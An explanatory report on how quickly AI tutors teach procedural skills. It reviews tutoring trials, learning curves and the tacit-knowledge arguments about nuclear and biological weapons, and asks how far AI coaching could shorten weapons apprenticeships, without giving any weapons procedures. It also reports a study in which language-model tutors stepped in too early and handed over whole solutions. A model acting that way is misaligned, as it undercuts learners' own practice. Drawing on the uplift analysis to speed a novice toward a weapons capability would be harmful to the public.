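# How quickly AI tutors can teach novices a practical skill, and what that implies for dangerous technical skills

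## What does a novice have to learn, and how is progress measured?

An AI tutor is software that responds to a learner's attempts with questions, hints, corrections or explanations. Older tutors use exercises and replies to common mistakes that programmers wrote by hand. Newer tutors are language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text, and can discuss almost any task a learner brings. Both kinds provide coaching, meaning guidance and feedback while the learner practises. Researchers have run randomized trials of AI tutors in physics, programming, school mathematics, English and simulated surgery. The results range from large gains to losses.

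These trials also bear on how much time an AI coach could save in teaching dangerous technical skills, which novices have usually needed years beside an expert to acquire. The answer depends on what novices learn in those years and on whether the usual measures of learning can be converted into time.

### What people learn beside an expert

A procedural skill is the ability to carry out a task reliably, rather than to state facts about it. Someone can explain why a bicycle stays upright without being able to ride one. Much of the difference is tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually gain by practicing beside someone who has it. The term goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell".

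An apprenticeship is the period of supervised practice in which a novice becomes able to work alone. In a passage that circulates as *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi explains that a novice needs a master as well as a manual because, by watching and copying, the apprentice absorbs the rules of the craft, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal on intelligence, Dennis recounts that this view also served Polanyi's political aim of keeping science free of state planning, since such knowledge would be too personal for any state to possess.

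The best-known field study of the idea is Collins (1974), *The TEA Set*, which traced how British laboratories learned to build a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or did not.

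Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and a considerable literature existed by then. The laboratories that succeeded relied on visits, telephone calls and transfers of staff, and often had to go back and ask again after a failure. Four of the twelve links Collins mapped between laboratories involved someone moving long-term. But a person who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days.

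Written accounts failed partly because people withheld information and partly because the laser builders themselves did not know what mattered. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first, and rival laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes because it believed the tolerances had to be very fine. Another British group had filed the same shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. A group outside Collins's sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and abandoned it.

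More open authors could have ended the secrecy, and further experiments could have ended the ignorance. Polanyi had in mind know-how that can't be put into words at all, and only that kind requires practice beside someone who has it. Collins's interviews don't separate the three cleanly. He mentions a later article that gave scale drawings and even part numbers, but its American readers began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. The people in this study were laser physicists, not novices, and they lacked only a little know-how about one device, which makes their trouble more striking.

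### The claim about dangerous technologies

If physicists could not copy a laser from the literature, published information may also be a poor guide to who can build a weapon. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made that argument about nuclear weapons in 1995. Their chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* contrasts explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, with tacit knowledge, which they cannot pass on entirely by impersonal means. Explicit knowledge is close to permanent once it has spread widely, but tacit knowledge can die with the people who hold it, so MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it possible to "uninvent" the bomb.

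MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of the wartime American project, interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories, and later attempts by other countries to build the bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), a newspaper summary of their research, reports that a spy gave Soviet designers a detailed description of the American device. Copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it, even though the project had some of Europe's best physicists and was Stalin's highest priority. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

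These comparisons do not isolate the effect of know-how. The Soviet Union had to build an entire industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years whatever its designers knew. The interviews may also be biased, since experts asked whether their judgement is indispensable have some reason to say yes. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that latecomers know the task is possible and roughly how hard it is, that people can bring relevant skills from civilian work, and that a cruder device might need much less know-how.

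Dennis reviews the same history and concludes, more defensibly, that a lack of tacit knowledge probably does not stop a programme but leads to more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. According to Dennis, the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer. Dennis also points out that the need for tacit knowledge changes over time. The first particle accelerators of one important type were so hard to reproduce that laboratories brought in the inventor's students. Firms can now buy a sophisticated accelerator as a finished product because manufacturers have built much of the know-how into the machine.

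For biological weapons, the leading advocate of the claim is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed former participants in the American and Soviet programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that success depended on intangible factors as well as on gathering the relevant information and expertise. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility whose staff were already leading civilian specialists but still needed about five years to gain the expertise particular to the programme, even with experienced people from another site to train them. American veterans, whose programme had started with no such trainers, told her that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

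The programme with trainers took five years rather than twenty, which suggests that trainers may speed up learning. But the comparison is between two institutions in different countries and decades, and it relies on participants' memories. "Felt they knew enough" is also a much weaker standard than a working laser. Individual skill did not explain all of the delay, either. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes one person's know-how from a team's communal knowledge, which no member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. She doubts that AI tools remove the barrier. Whether or not she is right, a coach who speeds up one person's learning does not also provide a team.

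### How a trial measures learning

The historical evidence has no comparison group, so nobody can say how long the Soviet specialists would have needed without their trainers. Tutoring trials deal with this problem by choosing at random which students get the tutor. If students chose for themselves, the keen ones might choose the tutor more often, and their better scores would partly reflect their keenness. In a simpler example from Kraft (2020), a guide to reading the results of education research, taller pupils score higher on tests, but only because they are older. Random assignment removes systematic differences like these, so if the groups are large enough, researchers can attribute a gap between them at the end to the programme.

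Tests use different scales, so researchers usually report the gap as an effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the standard deviation (SD) of scores:

**effect size = (average of the tutored group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD**

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores on a test have an SD of 20 points, and tutored students average 5 points more than untutored students, the effect size is 0.25 SD.

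Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) supplies a real figure. Google and its partner Fab AI ran a trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, and chance decided which half of the classrooms would use a tutoring mode of Gemini, Google's language model, in some of their lessons. After about two months the effect size was 0.258 SD. To turn that into a percentile, assume that scores follow the usual bell curve. A student exactly in the middle of the group stands at the 50th percentile. On a bell curve, about 60% of people score below a point 0.258 SD above the average, so the same student would move up to about the 60th percentile. (Google also converts the gain into years of schooling, which takes further assumptions.)

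The percentile gain from a given effect depends on where the student starts. Kraft shows that an effect of 0.23 SD lifts a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th, but from the 10th only to the 15th. Google's estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.027 to 0.488 SD. That would put the middle student anywhere from the 51st percentile to the 69th. The scores of tutored and untutored students also overlap heavily. With an effect of 0.258 SD, a randomly chosen tutored student outscores a randomly chosen untutored one about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

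This is still a big effect by the standards of education research. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's old convention counts 0.2 SD as small and 0.8 as large, but Kraft points out that it came from a few tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Effects in real schools are much smaller. Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, found a median of 0.10 SD in randomized trials of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries. In Kraft's *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), 36% of the effects from randomized trials that used standardized tests were below 0.05 SD.

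Measured progress also depends heavily on the choice of test. Effects on narrow tests that researchers design around their own programme are often two to four times as large as effects on broad standardized ones, according to Kraft, and tests given straight after a programme tend to show larger effects than tests given months later. Transfer means doing well on tasks that differ from those practised, and retention means still being able to perform the skill after days, weeks or months. A high score on a narrow test on the last day of a course is weak evidence of either.

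The 0.258 SD in Sierra Leone is an intention-to-treat effect, which means the effect of being assigned to a programme, whether or not the person used it. Attendance records showed that 69% of students in the Gemini classrooms reached the 12 hours that Google had asked for. Google estimated the effect of completing those 12 hours at 0.380 SD. Such an estimate is roughly the assignment effect divided by the share of students who completed the hours, and 0.258 divided by 0.69 is about 0.37. This assumes that assignment raised scores only through use of the tutor. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would be less reliable, because it would bring back the self-selection that randomization had removed.

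A school ministry deciding whether to buy tablets should use the intention-to-treat effect, because some pupils will ignore the tablets. The higher figure is probably more accurate for someone determined to learn a skill, since that person will use the coach.

### Scores and time

Trials of AI tutors can measure at least three things. For a novice learning to solder circuit boards, assisted performance is how well they solder with the AI available, and unassisted performance is how well they solder after it is taken away. Time to proficiency is how long they need to reach a fixed standard, such as 95 sound joints out of 100.

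Assisted and unassisted performance can differ, because a person can follow good instructions all afternoon and remember few of them. Schools care mostly about unassisted performance, but both matter for security. Someone who can consult the AI throughout needs only assisted performance, at least for steps that leave time to stop and ask. Unassisted performance matters if a company cuts off access, or if a step must be done too quickly to type a question.

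Time to proficiency is the outcome closest to the historical claim, which is about years of delay. Most tutoring trials do not measure it. They give everyone the same number of weeks and compare scores at the end. Such a comparison can settle little, as an invented example shows. Suppose an uncoached learner's score after *t* weeks is 100 × (1 − e^(−t/10)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Working alone requires a score of 90. The table compares the uncoached learner with three others, each with a different kind of coach.

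| Learner | Score at week 4 | Weeks to reach 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No coach | 33 | 23 |
| Coach makes learning 25% faster throughout | 39 | 18 |
| Coach gives a one-week head start and nothing after | 39 | 22 |
| Coach speeds up the early stages, but the learner levels off at 80 | 39 | never |

A four-week trial would show the same gain for all three coaches, even though one saves the learner nearly five weeks, another saves one week, and the third leaves the learner permanently short of the standard. Real learning curves are messier, but there too the early part is weak evidence about the late part, where apprentices spend most of their time.

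A fixed standard also affects how to interpret an average gain. Suppose the standard is 2 SD above the untutored average, so that about 2.3% of untutored people meet it. If tutoring raises everyone by 0.258 SD, about 4.1% meet it. Nearly 96% of the tutored group still fall short, which is reassuring about the typical novice but less so about the total number of people who can do the task, which has almost doubled. The same mismatch is familiar from work on children's reading, where Jonathan Stern of the research institute RTI International has contrasted large effect sizes with disappointing progress towards proficiency benchmarks.

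Measuring time to proficiency directly requires a different kind of trial. Researchers would have to set the standard in advance, randomly assign learners to a coach or no coach, have each one practise until they met the standard, and count the hours. They would also have to track those who gave up, because if the slowest learners quit and were left out of the results, the coach would appear to teach faster than it did.

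## How does coaching with feedback speed up learning?

Time to proficiency depends on how many attempts a skill takes and how long each attempt lasts, including any wait to find out what went wrong:

**time to proficiency = number of attempts × (time per attempt + wait for feedback)**

A coach can shorten the wait for feedback, and can reduce the number of attempts needed if the learner learns more from each one. A coach usually can't shorten the attempt itself. For example, bread dough takes just as long to rise when the baker has a coach.

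### From a stated rule to a fluent procedure

*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), by the Carnegie Mellon psychologist John Anderson, gives the best-known account of what changes over those attempts. For example, someone learning to change gear in a car at first knows the procedure only as a set of statements: press the clutch, move the lever, let the clutch up slowly. Anderson called this declarative knowledge. The driver has to recall each statement and work out how to move their hands and feet, which is slow and takes so much attention that a question from a passenger can spoil the gear change.

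Anderson argued that practice turns these statements into if-then rules, which the learner can follow without recalling the statements. Rules that always follow one another then merge, so that pressing the clutch, moving the gear lever and releasing the clutch become one movement. Anderson called this knowledge compilation, after the software that turns readable code into instructions a computer can run quickly. In a last and much longer stage, practice strengthens the rules that work and narrows those that apply too widely, such as a rule to change up at the same engine speed on a steep hill as on the flat.

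Once the driver applies the rules automatically, they no longer need them in words and may forget the wording. That would explain part of what Polanyi described, because a master who began with stated rules may no longer be able to state them. It doesn't explain know-how that nobody had put into words, such as which dimensions mattered in the lasers Collins studied. In such a case, a coach can still judge results but can't offer a rule.

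Feedback matters in Anderson's account because practice makes both right and wrong rules fluent. A driver who rests a foot on the clutch still gets where they are going, so they repeat the mistake every day. Anderson favoured correcting errors immediately, partly because the learner still remembers the reasoning behind the step and partly because it keeps them from being lost for long.

Each further attempt brings less improvement than the one before. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described this as a power law, which *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives as Y = aX^(−b). Y is the error rate or the time a task takes, X is the number of attempts, *a* reflects the difficulty of the skill, and *b* reflects the rate of learning. In an invented example where the error rate is 40% on the first attempt and *b* is 0.5, the rate falls to 10% by the 16th attempt and to 5% only by the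 64th. Improvement also slowed among schoolchildren learning musical pitches in China. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* reports that their average accuracy rose from 65.6% on the first practice of a pitch to 70.4% on the fifth, but only to 72.7% on the thirtieth.

That paper also cites a warning from Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort that an exponential curve usually fits one person's progress better than a power law, which appears partly because researchers average over many people. The difference matters when estimating how long it takes to reach a high standard. On an exponential curve, each halving of errors takes the same number of attempts, so a learner who got from 40% to 10% in 15 attempts would need about eight more to reach 5%, rather than the 48 more that a power law would predict.

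### What a tutor does during practice

A tutor first has to choose a task of the right difficulty. Learners gain little from a task they have already mastered, or from one so hard that they can't tell which of its many steps failed. Chung and colleagues tested this part of tutoring separately in an optional programming course in Taiwan. All the students had the same AI tutor, but some got problems in an order that adapted to them and others in a fixed order from easy to hard. The adaptive order helped, and The Hechinger Report adds that students from less elite schools appeared to benefit more. The students were volunteers, and many were highly motivated, so the result may not apply to reluctant learners.

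A tutor has to watch the student's attempt. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that learning during human tutoring clusters at the moments when a student gets stuck, makes an error or hesitates. A tutor who sees only the final answer misses most of these moments. The paper also describes a bicycle-repair experiment in which pairs working side by side finished about a quarter faster than pairs working remotely, and a head-mounted video link did not make up the difference. In a follow-up, seeing the workspace let remote helpers time their instructions better, but keeping the camera on the right part took effort.

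Older systems locate the error by comparing each step with a model of the task. In the 1980s, Anderson's group built the LISP tutor to teach the programming language LISP. It contained hundreds of if-then rules for writing correct programs and hundreds more for typical mistakes. After each step, the software looked for a rule that would have produced it. If a faulty rule matched, that rule identified the error and the software had a prepared reply. This works well until a student does something the programmers hadn't anticipated. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) call this the authoring problem in *Turning Errors into Successes*, and say it has limited tutoring software for forty years.

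A language model can reply to what the learner wrote without a list of mistakes, so it can also handle questions outside any planned path. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* stresses this advantage. But the model's diagnosis may be wrong. Kotalwar and colleagues cite studies in which models that read images misdiagnosed the errors in struggling students' handwritten mathematics, even after someone had redrawn the work neatly. An older tutor gives a useless reply to an unfamiliar mistake, but the learner can at least easily recognise that the reply is useless. A language model may fluently explain an error the learner did not make, and a novice would struggle to notice.

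Older tutoring systems usually give hints in three levels. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists them as a pointer to the error, a reminder of the relevant principle, and finally the answer to the step. Some students click straight through to the answer and learn less. The designers of a digital tutor for the US Navy ruled out giving answers at all.

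Last, the tutor must decide when to move on. Albert Corbett and Anderson introduced a method called knowledge tracing, in which the software keeps a running estimate of the probability that the learner knows a rule, and goes on to the next one when it reaches a threshold such as 95%. Here is an invented example. The estimate starts at 50%. Someone who knows the rule still slips 10% of the time, someone who doesn't know it guesses right 20% of the time, and each attempt brings a 10% chance of learning it. After one right answer the probability becomes

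0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82,

and the chance of having learned the rule on that attempt lifts it to 0.84. A second right answer takes it to 0.96, and the learner moves on. Had the first answer been wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 0.20, and the learner would have needed three right answers in a row. The method saves attempts on rules a learner already knows and spends them on the others. It also requires the programmers to break the skill into separate rules and to have many short tasks for each, which is easy in algebra and much harder in, say, carpentry.

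### Two sigma and its correction

Much of the enthusiasm for tutoring goes back to Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), Bloom reported that the average tutored student scored about two standard deviations above the average student in an ordinary class, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 98th. The figure came from experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students, who taught schoolchildren probability or cartography for about three weeks. The children learned in an ordinary class, with a tutor, or in a class that used mastery learning, which means regular tests and extra help for pupils who fall short.

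That third group, which had no tutors, gained about one standard deviation. The tutored children also had the tests and the extra help, so tutoring itself accounted for only part of their two-standard-deviation gain. In a 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, Kurt VanLehn noted that in one of the experiments the tutors required children to score 90% before moving on, while the mastery class required only 80%. That higher threshold probably also accounted for some of the gain.

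VanLehn then averaged many experiments that compared tutoring with no tutoring. Human tutors improved learning by 0.79 SD, well under half of Bloom's figure. Software that gave feedback on each step improved it by 0.76 SD, and software that judged only final answers by 0.31. Software that split the steps more finely improved it by only 0.40 SD, so making feedback more detailed than about a single step seems to bring no further benefit.

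James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher later found a median effect of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations of tutoring software, but the effects were much smaller on standardized tests than on tests written for the evaluation, as Kraft also describes. For human tutoring, Asher and colleagues cite a review of 36 studies with an average effect of 0.32 SD. These results suggest that tutoring helps by between a third and three-quarters of a standard deviation, depending heavily on the test, and that a gain of two standard deviations is unrealistic.

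### The same score in fewer hours

The early evaluations of the LISP tutor are more useful here than most later work because they measured time. Anderson and Brian Reiser reported in *The LISP Tutor* (1985) that students took 26.5 hours to get through a set of exercises on their own, 15 hours with the computer tutor (43% less) and 11.4 hours with a human tutor (57% less). All three groups did about equally well on a test afterwards, so a comparison of test scores alone would have missed the benefit of tutoring. The groups were small, though, and the tutor's own developers ran the comparison.

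In *Locus of Feedback Control in Computer-Based Tutoring* (2001), Corbett and Anderson then compared four versions of a programming tutor to find which kind of feedback was responsible for the time saved. One stopped students at each error until they fixed it, another marked errors but let students carry on, a third commented only on request, and the fourth gave no help with the steps. Students who had to fix each error immediately finished fastest, in roughly a third of the time taken by students without help. The three versions with feedback led to similar test scores, so immediate correction helped students reach the same level sooner, mostly by sparing them hours of hunting for mistakes.

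Trials with language models show something similar on a smaller scale. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarizes one that Pankiewicz and Baker ran with 248 programming students. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, explained error messages to some of the students, who fixed their errors faster than the others.

### How much does each attempt teach?

Anderson's colleague Kenneth Koedinger and co-workers studied the other part of the formula, the number of attempts, in *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate* (2023). They analysed 1.3 million responses in 27 datasets from online practice systems, covering mathematics, science and languages from primary school to college. Although students had usually had a lecture or a reading first, they got only about 65% of first attempts right, with the weaker half starting at about 55% and the stronger half at about 75%. After that,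 nearly everyone improved at about the same rate, around 2.5 percentage points per attempt.

Each attempt added about 0.1 to the log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A typical student in the weaker half starts at 55% correct, where the log odds are 0.20, and needs about 12 attempts to reach 80%, where they are 1.39. A typical student in the stronger half starts at 75%, where the log odds are 1.10, and needs about three. Older studies had found that the slowest pupils in a class take three to five times as long as the fastest to learn the same material. Koedinger's result suggests that much of this gap comes from differences in starting point rather than talent.

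*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar result from a separate analysis of over 612,000 student interactions with online chemistry courses at two-year colleges. Students with weak mathematics started lower on the mathematical topics but learned them at nearly the same rate as other students.

If this holds for practical skills, a novice's progress depends mainly on getting enough good practice, and less on talent. It is far from certain that it does, because all of these students practised short tasks, with immediate feedback and help after errors, in systems that experts had built to teach exactly those tasks. Those conditions may be why the students learned at similar rates. The data also don't show whether a better coach could raise everyone's learning rate, because the students being compared all had the same coach.

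*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that students who received written AI feedback were about 9% more likely to solve the problem on any given attempt than students who received none. If the chance of success stayed constant across attempts, a student who would otherwise need 40 attempts would need about 37. The researchers did not fully randomize who got the feedback, so this modest saving may partly reflect differences between the students. AI feedback given as test cases (sample inputs on which the program fails) brought no such benefit.

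### When a faster reply saves time

Faster feedback saves a larger share of the learning time when each attempt is short. Suppose a skill takes 40 attempts of 30 minutes each, and the learner waits an hour after each one for an expert to look at the result, for a total of 60 hours. An AI coach that cuts the wait to five minutes reduces the total to about 23 hours. Now suppose each attempt takes two days, because something has to grow, dry or cure. The coach still saves about 37 hours, but the total without it is nearly 82 days.

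| Length of one attempt | 40 attempts, one-hour wait | 40 attempts, five-minute wait | 30 attempts, five-minute wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 60 hours | 23 hours (61% less) | 17.5 hours (71% less) |
| 2 days | 82 days | 80 days (2% less) | 60 days (26% less) |

The last column assumes that coaching also reduces the number of attempts from 40 to 30. This adds little to the time saved by quick replies on the short task, but it accounts for almost all of the benefit on the long task. The LISP experiments and nearly all trials of AI tutors belong in the first row, because a programming exercise or an algebra problem takes minutes. Their time savings don't carry over to long tasks unless the coach also helps the learner learn more from each attempt.

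The table leaves out two opposing effects. Learners waiting for an expert can often read or prepare the next attempt, so an hour's wait may delay them by less than an hour. But a coach who is watching may catch a mistake in the first hour of a two-day job, and the learner can then start again without losing the two days. The coach has to see the work as it happens to do this, so a learner who only describes the result afterwards doesn't get this benefit.

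### Answers, hints and interruptions

Whether coaching helps novices learn more from each attempt depends on how and when the coach helps, and results from recent trials conflict on both. In a November 2026 review of 52 causal studies of generative AI in education for a Stanford group, Walker, Fesler and colleagues concluded that studies of when to give support had inconsistent results.

Cao and colleagues found that college students learned more when AI feedback gave them the answer immediately than when it gave a hint first. They randomly assigned 199 students studying a principle for combining words and pictures in teaching materials to one of the two kinds of feedback. One group got the correct answer with an explanation straight after each response. The other first got encouragement and a hint, and got the answer only if they still struggled. Both groups practised for about half an hour.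 On the final test, the students who got immediate answers scored 11.24 out of 20 and those who got hints first scored 10.40, a gap of roughly 0.3 SD, though the students who got hints felt more encouraged and more independent.

Asher and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They recruited 400 adults who could not set up an equation for the length of a fence, and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback: the correct answer alone, the answer with a standard explanation, the answer with that explanation and an explanation of their own error, or a dialogue in which a language model asked questions to help them work it out. The dialogue group resolved 64% of their errors during practice and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the explanation groups on questions like the ones they had practised. The researchers had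 predicted that the dialogue would not help. Explaining a person's own error, which many people expect AI tutors to do well, was no better than the standard explanation, and neither was clearly better than showing the answer alone.

The results may differ because the tasks did. Most of Cao's questions were multiple choice, where a hint mainly leads students to guess again, and students who kept resubmitting did worse. In Asher's trial, people learned to set up an equation, which is a procedure, and each question in the dialogue had them practise another small part of it. Asher's trial is therefore the better guide to procedural skill. But the dialogue took nearly twice as long, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra time on more problems. Withholding answers doesn't guarantee learning either. In Türkiye, school pupils whose tutor gave only hints did no better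 than classmates with a textbook.

In a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that telling students what to change nearly tripled the odds that they revised their work, compared with prompting them to reflect on it. A mixture of the two did better still. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which summarizes that trial, also describes one by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. The learners did all of the work and the AI only commented. The gain was 0.98 SD, which is large for a practical skill, though the trial covered only one kind of conversation.

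Novices often don't know what to ask, which is an argument for a tutor that steps in without waiting for a question. Kotalwar and colleagues tested this with 117 adults who solved calculus problems on paper, tutored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one group the tutor could read only typed messages. In the second it could also see the page through a phone camera when someone asked for help, and in the third it could see the page throughout and interrupt. People liked the interruptions, and about a third of those who got them wanted more, but the groups' scores on a test without help did not differ detectably. With around 39 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. There was weak evidence that the interruptions helped people who knew least to begin with.

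Other comparisons have had similar results. TUM's *Should AI Ask First?* (2026) found no significant difference in learning between people whose AI mentor took the initiative and people whose mentor waited. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026), pupils used an AI tutor with human tutors in support. Pupils just on either side of the cut-off for proactive human help did about equally well.

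One reason may be that language models are bad at judging when to step in. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four models taught another model that played a student thinking aloud. The teachers stepped in on about 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the student's reasoning. Two of them interrupted nearly every time the student was about to get the answer right. Human volunteers in the same role stepped in later and less often, and tended to give hints where the models gave whole solutions. The models' help did not reliably carry over to new problems. A simulated student may not learn as a person does, and newer models may interrupt less, but stepping in too early and too often would reduce any advantage of watching a student closely.

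There is some evidence that a short wait for feedback does no harm. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026), 148 adults followed a programming tutorial with AI feedback. People who waited 60 seconds for it wrote more complex programs than people who waited five (a difference of 0.55 SD), without spending significantly more time on the task. Perhaps they used the minute to think. The study did not test what anyone had learned, so it is better evidence about effort than about skill. It still suggests that cutting a wait from an hour to a few minutes helps far more than cutting it from a minute to a few seconds.

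The benefit of delaying help for longer is less certain. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, asked 97 graduate students to write hints for faulty programs to practise finding errors. Students who wrote a hint before seeing one from GPT-4, then revised their own, produced the best hints. In the first week, they also took more than twice as long as students who worked alone or could consult the AI from the start. The three groups did not differ significantly on a six-question test at the end of the course, but a test that short could detect only a large effect.

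Most people who teach themselves with a chatbot use one without any of these designs. It responds only when asked and has access only to what they type or upload, so how well they learn depends a lot on what they ask. A little training in asking questions may help a lot. *HelpCoach* (2026) studied 40 college students learning web programming with a chatbot. Some had an add-on that prompted them to specify what they needed to know and what kind of help they wanted. These students asked more specific questions and retained more than students who had only had a lesson beforehand in asking for help.

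## Can an AI tutor match good human teaching?

In VanLehn's review, the best older tutoring software was nearly as effective as human tutors, but only in subjects whose rules programmers had written by hand. Language models don't have that limit, but few trials have tested whether they teach as well as a competent person. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found strong causal evidence in only 20.

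### The Harvard physics trial

The best-known comparison is *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), which reports a trial that the physics lecturers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller ran at Harvard with three colleagues in autumn 2023. The 194 participants were taking Kestin's introductory course for life-science students. In the first week, half of them learned about surface tension in class, while the other half studied it at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the next week for a lesson on fluid flow. Since every student learned one topic each way, differences in ability between the two groups can't easily explain the result.

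The class was a demanding comparison for the AI tutor. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin doesn't give traditional lectures but uses what physicists call active learning. Students work on problems together while the instructor gives feedback, offering short explanations only after they have struggled for a while.

The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT, and the instructors built much of their own teaching into it. Students at home did the same activities as students in class. Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for the classroom, along with the correct solutions so that it would not produce wrong ones. Its instructions were to keep replies to a few sentences, reveal one step at a time, and encourage students to try a step before seeing the answer.

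Students took a short test before and after each lesson. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports average final scores of 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 in class, and gains about twice as large with the tutor. These figures imply that students started at about 2.8 and gained about 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. *AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), an economics lecturer's blog post about the preprint, puts the tutor's advantage at 0.63 standard deviations after adjusting for the pre-test, a midterm exam and earlier proficiency in physics. That would lift the middle student in the class to about the 74th percentile.

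Kestin's preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported that students learned "more than twice as much in less time". The published abstract has "significantly more in less time", which is the better description, because a ratio of two small gains depends heavily on the starting score. With the same final scores, the gain with the tutor would be 1.7 times the gain in class if students had started at 2.5, and 2.6 times if they had started at 3.1. The gap between the groups would be 0.8 points in both cases.

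The students with the tutor learned more in less time, so they probably reached the class's level sooner on these two topics. The trial didn't measure time to proficiency, however, and we can't infer from the doubled gain that the tutor would halve it.

### Why the tutor did so well

The trial compared students working alone at their own pace with a class that had to move together. The researchers attribute the AI tutor's advantage to personal feedback and self-pacing, both of which a human tutor would also have provided. The advantage may therefore be due as much to individual tuition as to AI.

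The tutor also depended on good human teachers, who had chosen the activities, solved the problems and predicted where students would go wrong. The trial therefore shows that software can deliver expert teaching to one student at a time, at least for two lessons. It doesn't show that a language model can work out what to teach in a field whose experts haven't written down this kind of guidance. That task is harder, and it is the one that matters for skills that novices have had to learn beside an expert.

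Other limits make the result hard to generalize. The students were at Harvard, and the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so students could not skip the work. Without that structure, an AI helper can do harm. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a trial in which one lowered college students' engagement and grades. The Harvard test measured understanding of physics right after the lesson. The study did not test retention later or include a physical task.

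Kestin was more cautious than the headlines. He told KQED that AI is good at introducing new material because this takes little knowledge of the individual student, and that humans are better at guiding someone whose history they know. He had also begun trying the tutor on homework, where it seemed to help with basic problems but not advanced ones. The tutor's model dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so AI tutors may now help with advanced problems too. But if some of that limit remains, an AI coach would save more time early in an apprenticeship than late in it.

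### A human behind every message

A British trial compared AI with human tutors, which is closer to the question than a comparison with a class. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, which runs an online mathematics platform for schools, reported it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training in how to teach. The trial ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools.

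Pupils answered multiple-choice questions and received help if they got the first question in a unit wrong. Of these pupils, 91 were randomly assigned to always get a hint written in advance for their particular mistake. The other 74 got a text chat with either an experienced teacher or LearnLM, chosen at random each time. In the LearnLM chats, a teacher read every message before the pupil saw it and could approve, edit or replace it.

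| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on retrying the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

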